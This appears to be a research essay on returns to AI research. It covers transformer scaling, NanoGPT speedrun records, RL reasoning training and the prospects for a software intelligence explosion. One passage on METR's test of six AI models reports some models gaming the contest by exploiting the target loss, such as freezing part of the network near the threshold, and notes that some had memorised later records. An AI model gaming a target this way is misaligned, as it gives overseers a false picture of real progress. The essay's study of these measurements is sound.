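Write s₁ and m₁ for the LSTM and s₂ and m₂ for the transformer. A transformer trained with C operations reaches an excess loss of m₂C^(−s₂). An LSTM needs C′ operations to match it, where

m₁ C′^(−s₁) = m₂ C^(−s₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the transformer's gain in efficiency:

C′/C = (m₁/m₂)^(1/s₁) × C^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

If the two slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Here it is 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM is the better network. The gain is about 6-fold at 10¹⁵, 91-fold at 10¹⁸ and 3,200-fold at 10²². (The published coefficients are rounded, so these values differ a little from the paper's own.)

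Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that computation doubled about every six months, a 4-fold increase each year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or 1.7, every year. A researcher who measured efficiency against LSTMs would record this growth as algorithmic progress, even if nobody had had a new idea since 2017. If computation stopped growing at 10²² operations, the advantage would stay at 3,200-fold and the recorded progress would stop.

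The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects what today's researchers have been adding.

Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360-fold when they extrapolate their curves to a typical frontier training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better division of computing power between parameters and data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they tested contributes a factor of 2.6. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, and better data and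 tokenizers could plausibly account for much of the difference. The two totals cover slightly different years, since Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and Ho and colleagues from 2014.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure relies on extending the curve by about five powers of ten, and small errors in slope grow large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way. With the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they instead held the coefficients m fixed, so the curves no longer passed through the measurements, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

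The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so better scaling methods for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. An LSTM's running summary has to hold less information over a short passage, so longer passages would probably favour the transformer more.

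Earlier studies of the slopes had mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid on translation, but they tested how loss responds to data, and half of the hybrid was a transformer.

I put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size. The transformer's advantage almost certainly grows over the range Gundlach and colleagues measured, since it rose from 6-fold to nearly 30-fold in their runs. Any claim that it reaches the thousands is a guess about training runs nobody has done.

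### Level jump or faster growth?

If the transformer had opened a large pool of new improvements, as in a reset, rather than giving a one-time gain, small experiments at a fixed scale should find rapid progress in the years after 2017. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes and data collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, against the usual estimate of 3-fold, and the recipes alone contributed only 1.24-fold. Together with the 1.33-fold gain from the four later changes in Gundlach and colleagues' test, this is fairly good evidence against a reset, at least for small models.

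A pure one-time gain doesn't fit either, because Ho and colleagues found no slowdown after 2018. The steeper slope explains both findings. At any fixed scale the transformer was a one-time gain, but the gain was larger at larger scales, so it kept growing as training runs grew. We can't tell from the data whether the transformer also changed how fast researchers found further ideas, because nobody has measured progress at a fixed scale within recurrent networks before 2017.

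Scale can't fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is a more likely cause.

Some later designs may, like the transformer, bring gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts networks as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it grows with scale. The studies disagree on its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. Gundlach and colleagues also mention Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a 2024 design whose developers claim a steeper scaling slope. Small experiments could easily undervalue such a design.

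### What this does to r

If research effort doubled every year from 2012 to 2023, the ratio estimate of r is the number of times efficiency doubled per year. Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months gives r = 12/8.4 ≈ 1.43. The next table instead uses Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves to compare a 2012 LSTM with a modern transformer at a single scale.

| Training computation | Gain, 2012–2023 | Ratio estimate of r |
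|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | 6× | 0.24 |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 91× | 0.59 |
| 10²⁰ operations | 540× | 0.83 |
| 10²² operations | 3,200× | 1.06 |

The researchers, their effort and their inventions are the same in every row. Better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks would add about 0.3 to each row if their gains don't depend on scale. The last row is the least certain, because the range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold for 2023 corresponds to an r between 0.8 and 1.4.

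A forecaster can separate out the part of r that comes from growing computation. If κ is the exponent 0.39 and g_C is the growth rate of training computation, then

measured r = (growth from new ideas + κ g_C)/g_I

With computation growing 4-fold a year and effort doubling, the second term contributes 0.78. This is an estimate of how much such data overstate r for a fixed stock of chips, a problem Chan and colleagues warn about. Cunningham and colleagues count the dependence of past algorithmic progress on growing computation as evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

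Forethought makes a similar correction, using figures that differ somewhat from the paper's current ones. By its figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in computation, but would have improved 155-fold if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The correction lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which roughly halves r. Even this slower progress comes almost entirely from the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

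Epoch AI thinks existing estimates of r may be too high for this reason. But they may also be too low, because they use 3-fold yearly progress, while Ho's best guess is now closer to 10-fold. Ho doesn't claim to know the net effect, but now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before.

Forethought also gives a reason why the correction could be too large. Automated researchers would have a fixed stock of chips, but a much larger one than anyone had in 2017, so an idea that depends on scale would help them more than it would have helped researchers then. On the fitted curves, if the transformer had not been discovered until training runs reached 10²² operations, it would have brought a 3,200-fold gain at once. Undiscovered methods may bring sudden gains in the same way at the scale of current training runs. The record from 2012 to 2023 contains one such discovery, or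 two if the better division of computing power is counted, and gives almost no information about how many are left.

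## Diminishing returns within transformer language-model research

At any fixed scale, the transformer looks like a one-time gain, so progress since its introduction has depended on people improving it. The best record of how hard that has become is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small transformer as quickly as possible. Entrants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and must reduce the network's loss on unseen text to 3.28. The initial time to beat was 45 minutes, set by Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

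### Record times since May 2024

The contest's GitHub page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), gives the date and contents of each record up to early 2025. The later times below come from the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, and from Wang (2026).

| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the row above |
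|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | – |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8× |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 min | 5.0× |
| Late January 2025 | 2.93 min | 1.7× |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | none |
| About October 2025 | 2.33 min | 1.3× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 1.6× |
| June 2026 | 1.33 min | 1.08× |

Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months and only about twice as fast over the next fourteen. (A change in the timing rules moved the January 2025 record back to 3.00 minutes.) During those fourteen months, the record hardly moved for five months, and a commenter on the forum post wrote that the contest had seemed saturated. The record then fell by more than half in eight months. An estimate of r from the first half of 2025 would have been roughly zero, and an estimate from the stagnant years of gas-discharge lamps would have been misleading in the same way.

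Most of the early ideas came from existing research. METR sorted the first 77 records by where the main idea came from. Ideas that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted for 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented for 1.6-fold. Measured in doublings of speed, 86% of the progress began with other people's research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention (Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of text), compared with about a third of the later records.

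### Hours of work per 1% gain

In July, METR (2026) tried to measure the human effort behind the records. Two of the most active contributors estimated that they spent a total of 142 hours on six records with a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Individual records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%. For the full history, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the hours from each record's code and discussion. Its estimates were lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied them by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62).

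The 82 records set between May 2024 and April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of labor in total and produced a 33-fold speed-up. Up to record 19, in January 2025, a 1% gain took about 1.3 hours, or about $200 at the assumed wage of $150 an hour. Since then it has taken about 16 hours, which METR rounds to $2,500.

Some of that twelvefold rise must be an artifact of the measure, because the hours don't include the research that early entrants borrowed. By the language model's estimates, an invented change takes about eight times as many hours per 1% as an imported one, so the shift towards invention could explain most of the rise. But METR told the model that invented techniques need more exploration than imported ones, which builds part of the gap into the estimate.

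More surprisingly, the hours needed for a 1% gain have stayed flat since January 2025. In the Jones law with λ = 1, those hours are proportional to A^β. METR found that a 1% gain took about as many hours when training took 1.5 minutes as when it took 3 minutes. Speed doubled between those two points, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. Taken literally, this would make r infinite, and a fixed team could halve the training time every 1,100 hours forever. METR doubts that the stability would last over a wider range.

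The two contributors described both a "standing on shoulders" effect, in which their tools and intuitions improved with practice, and a "fishing out" effect, in which the remaining ideas became fewer and harder to find. Neither thought that records had become quicker to produce.

One doubling is a very short range for estimating β, though. If β were 1, the effort per 1% gain would have risen from perhaps 11 hours to 22, and the effort estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. For record 46, the language model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40. One contributor also spent some 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about general ideas, which METR did not assign to any record. Counting those hours would raise the recent average from 16 hours per 1% gain to about 22. METR adds that entrants can now merge changes that might not have seemed worth merging a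 year ago, because large gains have become scarce. A 1% gain in 2026 may therefore be less useful outside the contest than a 1% gain in 2024.

### An early and a late return

The hour estimates allow a rough calculation of the local return in each period. Speed rose 14-fold up to record 19 and 2.3-fold afterwards, and cumulative hours went from about 330 to 1,650 in the second period. If the count of hours starts at zero in May 2024, the local return in the second period is 0.53, well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

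But the first entrants built on Karpathy's code, which already contained years of other people's work. The next table shows how the returns change with the number of earlier hours counted.

| Earlier hours credited | Return up to record 19 | Return since record 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 7.0 |

Nobody knows which row is right, so we can't tell from the contest whether r is above or below 1. The fall between the two periods is better supported, at sevenfold to twelvefold in the rows with both figures, but it depends on the assumption that the borrowed ideas took almost no effort. If the first 14-fold speed-up had needed 16 hours per 1%, as recent work has, it would have taken about 4,300 hours instead of 330, and there would be no sign of diminishing returns.

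A return calculated this way also rises over time when each 1% speedup takes the same number of hours, because those hours become a smaller share of the growing total. Just after record 19, another 16 hours added 4.8% to total hours and 1% to speed, a local return of 0.21. By record 82, another 16 hours still added 1% to speed but only 1% to total hours, a local return of 1.0.

### Six AI models start from record 78

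METR also had six AI models try to improve the code from March 2026, when the record was 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. METR chose a late starting point because, in trial runs from a 2024 record, some models had memorized the improvements that came next.

After METR re-ran the results to remove timing noise, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, while GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR's summary measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI system and a human would achieve the same gain, and above which the human is more cost-effective. It was between $0 and $3,300, but it depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if a 1% gain by a human costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if that gain costs $10,000.

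The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' changes but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other changes exploited the target loss, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

These runs reflect the limits of the models doing the searching more than a shortage of improvements to find. Other contributors took the record from 85.56 seconds to 79.7 by June, a gain of about 7%, so plenty of improvements remained when the six models stalled. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, an automated system built by the company Recursive then cut the time to 77.5 seconds (Wang gives 77.34). The company Prime Intellect logged about 10,000 runs by AI agents on a version of the contest and found the agents very good at tuning and at combining known methods. But they struggled to produce new ideas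 and needed fresh human records to keep improving. Stronger models could do better. METR's test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as the news site The Decoder pointed out.

### Laboratory inputs against pretraining gains

The whole contest took roughly half of one person's working time for two years. The frontier laboratories supply a much larger test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that their total staff grew twofold to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that AI chips in total grow about 3.3-fold a year. To combine the two, they weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending. Suppose that salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate they cite has it for training models, and that staff grow 2.5-fold a year. Then

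g_I = (1/3) ln 2.5 + (2/3) ln 3.3 = 1.10 a year

which is a threefold rise. The usual estimate for pretraining efficiency is also about threefold a year, and Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in the data up to 2023.

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily at 1.10 a year in log terms, or about threefold, β equals λ, so r is 1 whether λ is 1 or 0.5. If λ is 1, a unit of research effort yields only a third as much proportional progress each year as it did the year before. By comparison, research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. At a fixed small scale, Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests efficiency gains of only about 1.5-fold a year, which would make β 2.7 if λ is 1 and effort grows at the same rate.

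Ideas for improving transformers appear to have become harder to find, about fast enough to cancel a threefold yearly rise in effort. This estimate is weak because it measures effort across whole companies but progress only in pretraining. Laboratories also hired people to sell products, run services and improve models after pretraining. If pretraining effort rose only 1.5-fold a year, β would be 0.37 and r would be 2.7.

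Most chips are used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If a useful experiment has to be some fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, experiments need more computing power as training runs grow. Training computation has been growing 4-fold to 5-fold a year and chips only 3.3-fold, so the number of such experiments would fall by about a quarter each year. With the same weights as before, research effort would then grow only 10% a year, β would be about 0.1, and steady pretraining gains would be almost no evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the computing power needed for experiments does grow with training runs.

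β can be near 0 in the speedrun and near 1 in the laboratories without contradiction. Speedrun entrants read papers, and METR's hours don't include the worldwide effort behind those papers, which has grown enormously. Three of the six records that METR asked about drew on outside literature. A growing supply of outside ideas would hold the effort per 1% improvement in the speedrun steady, much as work on shogi engines helped Stockfish.

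### Improvements the contest leaves out

The contest's rules exclude a large part of the field, because entrants may not change the training text or how the program splits it into tokens. In January 2025 one entrant used a better tokenizer and finished in 2.77 minutes, 7% less than the record of 2.99. GitHub lists the run as outside the rules. By METR's count, no record after the nineteenth gained more than 8%, so this forbidden change helped about as much as the best permitted ones.

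Other researchers attribute even more of the progress to data. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, about half of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues relay an argument from the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. They suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost. It may be easier to keep producing data for the later stages of training, and AI systems could help.

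Contests with different rules would draw on different ideas. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a sister contest, fixes the data at 100 million tokens and allows unlimited computing power. Its organisers say this makes very different methods promising, including very large networks with strong protection against memorising the text, and optimizers too slow for a speedrun.

The speedrun's small scale is also a limitation. Some studies find that the gains from mixture-of-experts networks grow with scale, but these networks are of little use in a contest where the whole run lasts 80 seconds. Laboratories could be making good progress on such designs without producing any speedrun records. Some speedrun tricks also won't work at larger sizes. Keller Jordan, who organises the contest, says that a method for limiting the network's output scores probably won't.

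To test how much of the gain carries over to larger models, he applied the contest's methods in October 2024 to a network of 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. Training it to match the GPT-2 model of that size on a test of common sense cost $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's version. The small network was by then about 3.5 times as fast as its own baseline, so much of the gain carried over, though this is one comparison at a fairly modest scale. Developers have also used Muon in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy has carried many speedrun ideas into a separate project, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that reaching GPT-2's level now costs about $73, against $43,000 in 2019, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

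That cost also reflects cheaper hardware, and even the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report measures training time on fixed hardware, not the number of operations. A note to METR's April analysis puts the saving in operations at 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from making chips do more operations per second, such as by storing numbers with fewer digits. Such savings matter for estimating how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, but several of them can only go so far, since a program that has gone from 32 bits per number to 8 can't do it again many times.

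If the speedrun stops producing records, people will have run out of ways to train one small network faster on fixed text with eight chips. Showing diminishing returns in transformer research as a whole would require evidence that efficiency gains at frontier scale were slowing across data, optimizers and network designs together while research effort kept rising. Outsiders can't currently check this because they have only uncertain estimates of the computing power that went into models released since 2024.

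## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models since 2024

The NanoGPT speedrun covers only pretraining. Since 2024, frontier labs have put growing effort into a later stage of training, in which they teach language models to reason at length by rewarding answers that a computer verifies as correct. This method is the most recent candidate for a new paradigm in AI research and the only one whose early years overlap with good records of what models can do.

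### How reasoning training works

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers give a pretrained model a problem, let it write an answer and score that answer. They choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use a typical version of this training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem and may write up to 12,288 tokens of working before each solution. Each attempt's score is 1 if correct or 0 if wrong, minus the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, and then the cycle repeats.

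The model can learn to solve a problem without being shown a solution, but it must already succeed some of the time. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns less from any fixed set of problems as it masters them, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Reasoning training became standard, and in its trend analysis Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

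Developers started with very little computing power for RL and increased it quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, or 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. They put the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. Epoch AI, guessing from outside the companies, put RL for o3 at 10% of pretraining in the notes to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it gave a range of 10% to 100%, because a slide at the launch implied that the two stages used equal compute.

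### The claim that RL opened a new pool of gains

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described RL for reasoning as a new paradigm in which everyone was still "very early on the scaling curve". He wrote that companies were spending so little on the RL stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. At about the same time, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that OpenAI researchers compared o1 to GPT-2, which suggested that several generations of rapid improvement lay ahead.

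The essay mixes two kinds of progress that matter differently for r. Finding many new ways to make RL work better would be a reset. But if developers just spent ten times as much on a stage that had been nearly free, models improved because an input grew, and those gains end when the input can't grow as fast. RL spending could rise a hundredfold, from 1% to 100% of pretraining spending, without doubling the total cost of training. After that, it can rise only as fast as the whole training budget.

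### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best test of whether progress sped up uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. This is an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the ratio of the two rates had a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

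Two lines fit better than one, but not overwhelmingly. They scored better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised their extra parameters. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve in that analysis.

The estimated date of the break fits poorly with the view that reasoning models caused it. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before the release of o1-preview on 12 September. The method may explain part of this mismatch. It fits two lines that must meet, so if reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September, the second line would have to start earlier to reach the new level.

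Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), one line for ordinary models and a separate one for reasoning models worked best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the report doesn't settle on an exact rate.

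In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

The baseline of 6 points a year may be too low because it starts with GPT-4, an unusually strong release, after which the record rose only 1.4 points in 13 months. But ordinary models, those without reasoning training, also began improving faster before reasoning models arrived. Their best score rose 10 points from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Reasoning training can't have caused that directly, though its methods may have spread to models that Epoch AI classes as ordinary. GPT-4's score also has a 90% interval of about 9 points, so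 any growth rate before 2024 is uncertain.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Reasoning models also use much more computing power to answer. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) said in his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* that a ChatGPT question without reasoning had cost less than a penny and that reasoning models opened a new way to scale. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this extra computing power is the main source of the recent gains. In OpenAI's charts for o1, RL improved scores modestly at a fixed answer length. It also let the model make good use of answers about 30 times as long, which improved scores far more.

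The ECI table supports part of this. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computing power on each answer, and these hold five of the 13 records among reasoning models. The gap between the standard and Pro versions grew from 0.5 points for o3 to 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The standard versions alone rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 158.7 a year later, or 11.4 points a year. That is slower than the record score rose, but well above the old pace. The standard versions may also have been using longer answers, which the table doesn't show.

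Longer answers make self-sustaining acceleration less likely, because the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many copies of a model that uses 30 times as many tokens.

The tests may favour reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL works well because a program can check the answer. Progress did not speed up on its fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The forum essay *General capability* argues that the spacing of ECI points depends on modelling choices, so a 10-point gain at one level need not be the same amount of progress as a 10-point gain at another.

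Gains on checkable tasks may not spread to other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

Staff growth is the hardest rival explanation to test. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of twofold to threefold growth a year covers 2023 to 2025 as a whole, so it can't show whether hiring sped up in 2024.

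### Published scaling results

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how RL improves with computing power, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted an S-curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

pass rate = P₀ + (P − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here C is the computing power used for RL, P₀ is the starting pass rate, P is the ceiling, M is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and s is the steepness. The original notation for the ceiling is A, which is different from the efficiency A in the Jones law. With s = 1, a model gets 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. The first two tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, and the third adds 8. A developer partway up the curve could easily mistake it for a straight line.

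The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, higher than that of any other published recipe tested.

Most changes to a recipe affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For example, storing the numbers in the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at small scale were worse at large scale, as with the LSTM and the transformer. RL research thus includes both ordinary efficiency gains and small versions of what Burtsev models as a raised limit. But the curve assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so its ceiling doesn't limit what the field can do. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, a larger model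 in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing power.

How much RL can add also depends on whether it teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes good existing ones more frequent. In the second case, what the model learned in pretraining would limit the gains. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original 16. This is weak evidence of new reasoning, because some of those strategies would probably have appeared in a larger sample from the untrained model.

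They also gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics, as one would expect if training had discarded rare but valid strategies. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues show that training could produce this gain by favouring rare strategies the model already had, without creating new ones.

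### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the effects of RL training and longer answers, using charts OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. On the AIME mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement took about 10,000 times as much RL training. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore improved scores only about as much as making answers three times as long.

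Ord then cites estimates that using 100 times as much computing power in pretraining improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times as much when it answers. Together with the earlier figure, this implies that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL. Large increases in RL were affordable only because it used almost no computing power at first.

These figures give a rough measure of efficiency. If a millionfold increase in RL is worth 100 times as much pretraining, each tenfold increase is worth about 2.15 times as much. Dividing 2.15 by the factor by which total training cost rises gives the net gain from each tenfold increase.

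| RL as a share of pretraining | Total training cost (pretraining = 1) | Net gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.0× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.2× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 0.4× |

The last step wastes computing power that would be better used for pretraining. On these numbers, scaling up RL gave a one-time total efficiency gain of about 2.3-fold, which the largest laboratories had nearly used up by late 2025. Ord thought another tenfold increase might still bring one more jump in reasoning ability, and expected later progress to come mostly from longer answers.

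By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 may have used several times as much RL relative to pretraining as o3, but it scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 147.1 for o3. xAI's and OpenAI's methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of using more RL.

There are good objections to Ord's argument. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes come from a few models and mostly one competition. Ord acknowledges that the trend is hard to check for other companies. The slopes are also specific to particular training recipes, and Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in both how fast performance improves and where it levels off. A better recipe could make the next tenfold increase in compute improve performance more than the last one did.

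The record also kept rising, from 150.3 when Ord published the essay to 162.5 in June 2026. This is evidence against an early stall in progress, but Ord didn't predict one, and longer answers may explain some of the 12-point gain. Ord's argument is most convincing about the cost of scaling RL by itself. It doesn't measure how fast researchers find better ways of doing RL, which r depends on.

### Efficiency across all stages of training

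The usual estimate of 3-fold yearly growth in efficiency covers only pretraining. Estimates that cover every stage are higher. According to *Anthropic CEO*, a summary of Amodei's essay posted on Hugging Face, Amodei estimated a gain of about 4-fold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in a 2020 paper. The 1.68-fold figure matches Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 16 months. Later estimates range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold, but they count more kinds of improvement than the pretraining estimate does, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up.

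We also can't infer a speed-up in efficiency directly from the ECI. Suppose the old pace of 8.3 points a year came from 4-fold growth in training computation and 3-fold growth in efficiency, or 12-fold growth in their product. If the relationship between growth and points stayed the same, 15.5 points a year would need 100-fold growth. If training computation still grew 4-fold, efficiency would have to grow 25-fold a year, far above any published estimate. Either a point on the index now takes less progress than it used to, or the index also reflects gains from longer answers and from training aimed at the kinds of tasks it contains. With research effort tripling each year, the 25-fold figure would imply an r of 2.9, which should not be used as an estimate.

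### What decay after a reset would look like

The extra growth from a reset fades faster when effort grows quickly, because researchers use up the new pool sooner. Suppose r is 1 throughout, effort triples every year, and a single reset in September 2024 doubled the growth rate. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of efficiency and was rising 8 points a year before the reset. The table compares the result with the actual ECI record, split at the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

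| Points a year | September 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One reset, λ = 1 | 12 | 9 |
| One reset, λ = 0.5 | 13 | 11 |
| Actual record | 14.8 | 14.9 |

The record shows no decay, though the pace is noisier over shorter periods. It was 17.6 points a year up to the release of o3, 12.2 over the next eight months and 15.0 over the six months after that. A forecaster who saw only the middle period might have concluded that the gains were running out.

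Steady growth is fairly good evidence against a single reset followed by unchanged conditions, but much weaker evidence that returns within the new paradigm are constant, because inputs didn't keep growing at their old rate. If r is 1, effort would have to grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold to keep growth at twice its old rate. Total research effort probably didn't grow that fast, but RL spending and the computing power models use to answer did for a while, and both raise the index without any new ideas.

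Several smaller resets could also have followed one another. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter credited human feedback after pretraining, then custom RL environments, then longer answers with keeping progress going whenever it seemed about to slow. The commenter thought many of these were nearing diminishing returns, and expected laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on RL environments by the time AI research is automated. If that is right, the steady line on the graph is a sum of S-curves. A lower β in the new paradigm would produce the same line, and two years of data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

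AI systems now also contribute to AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

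If this is right, effective research effort at Anthropic has grown much faster than its staff. Counting only people when estimating r would then wrongly attribute the whole improvement to better returns.

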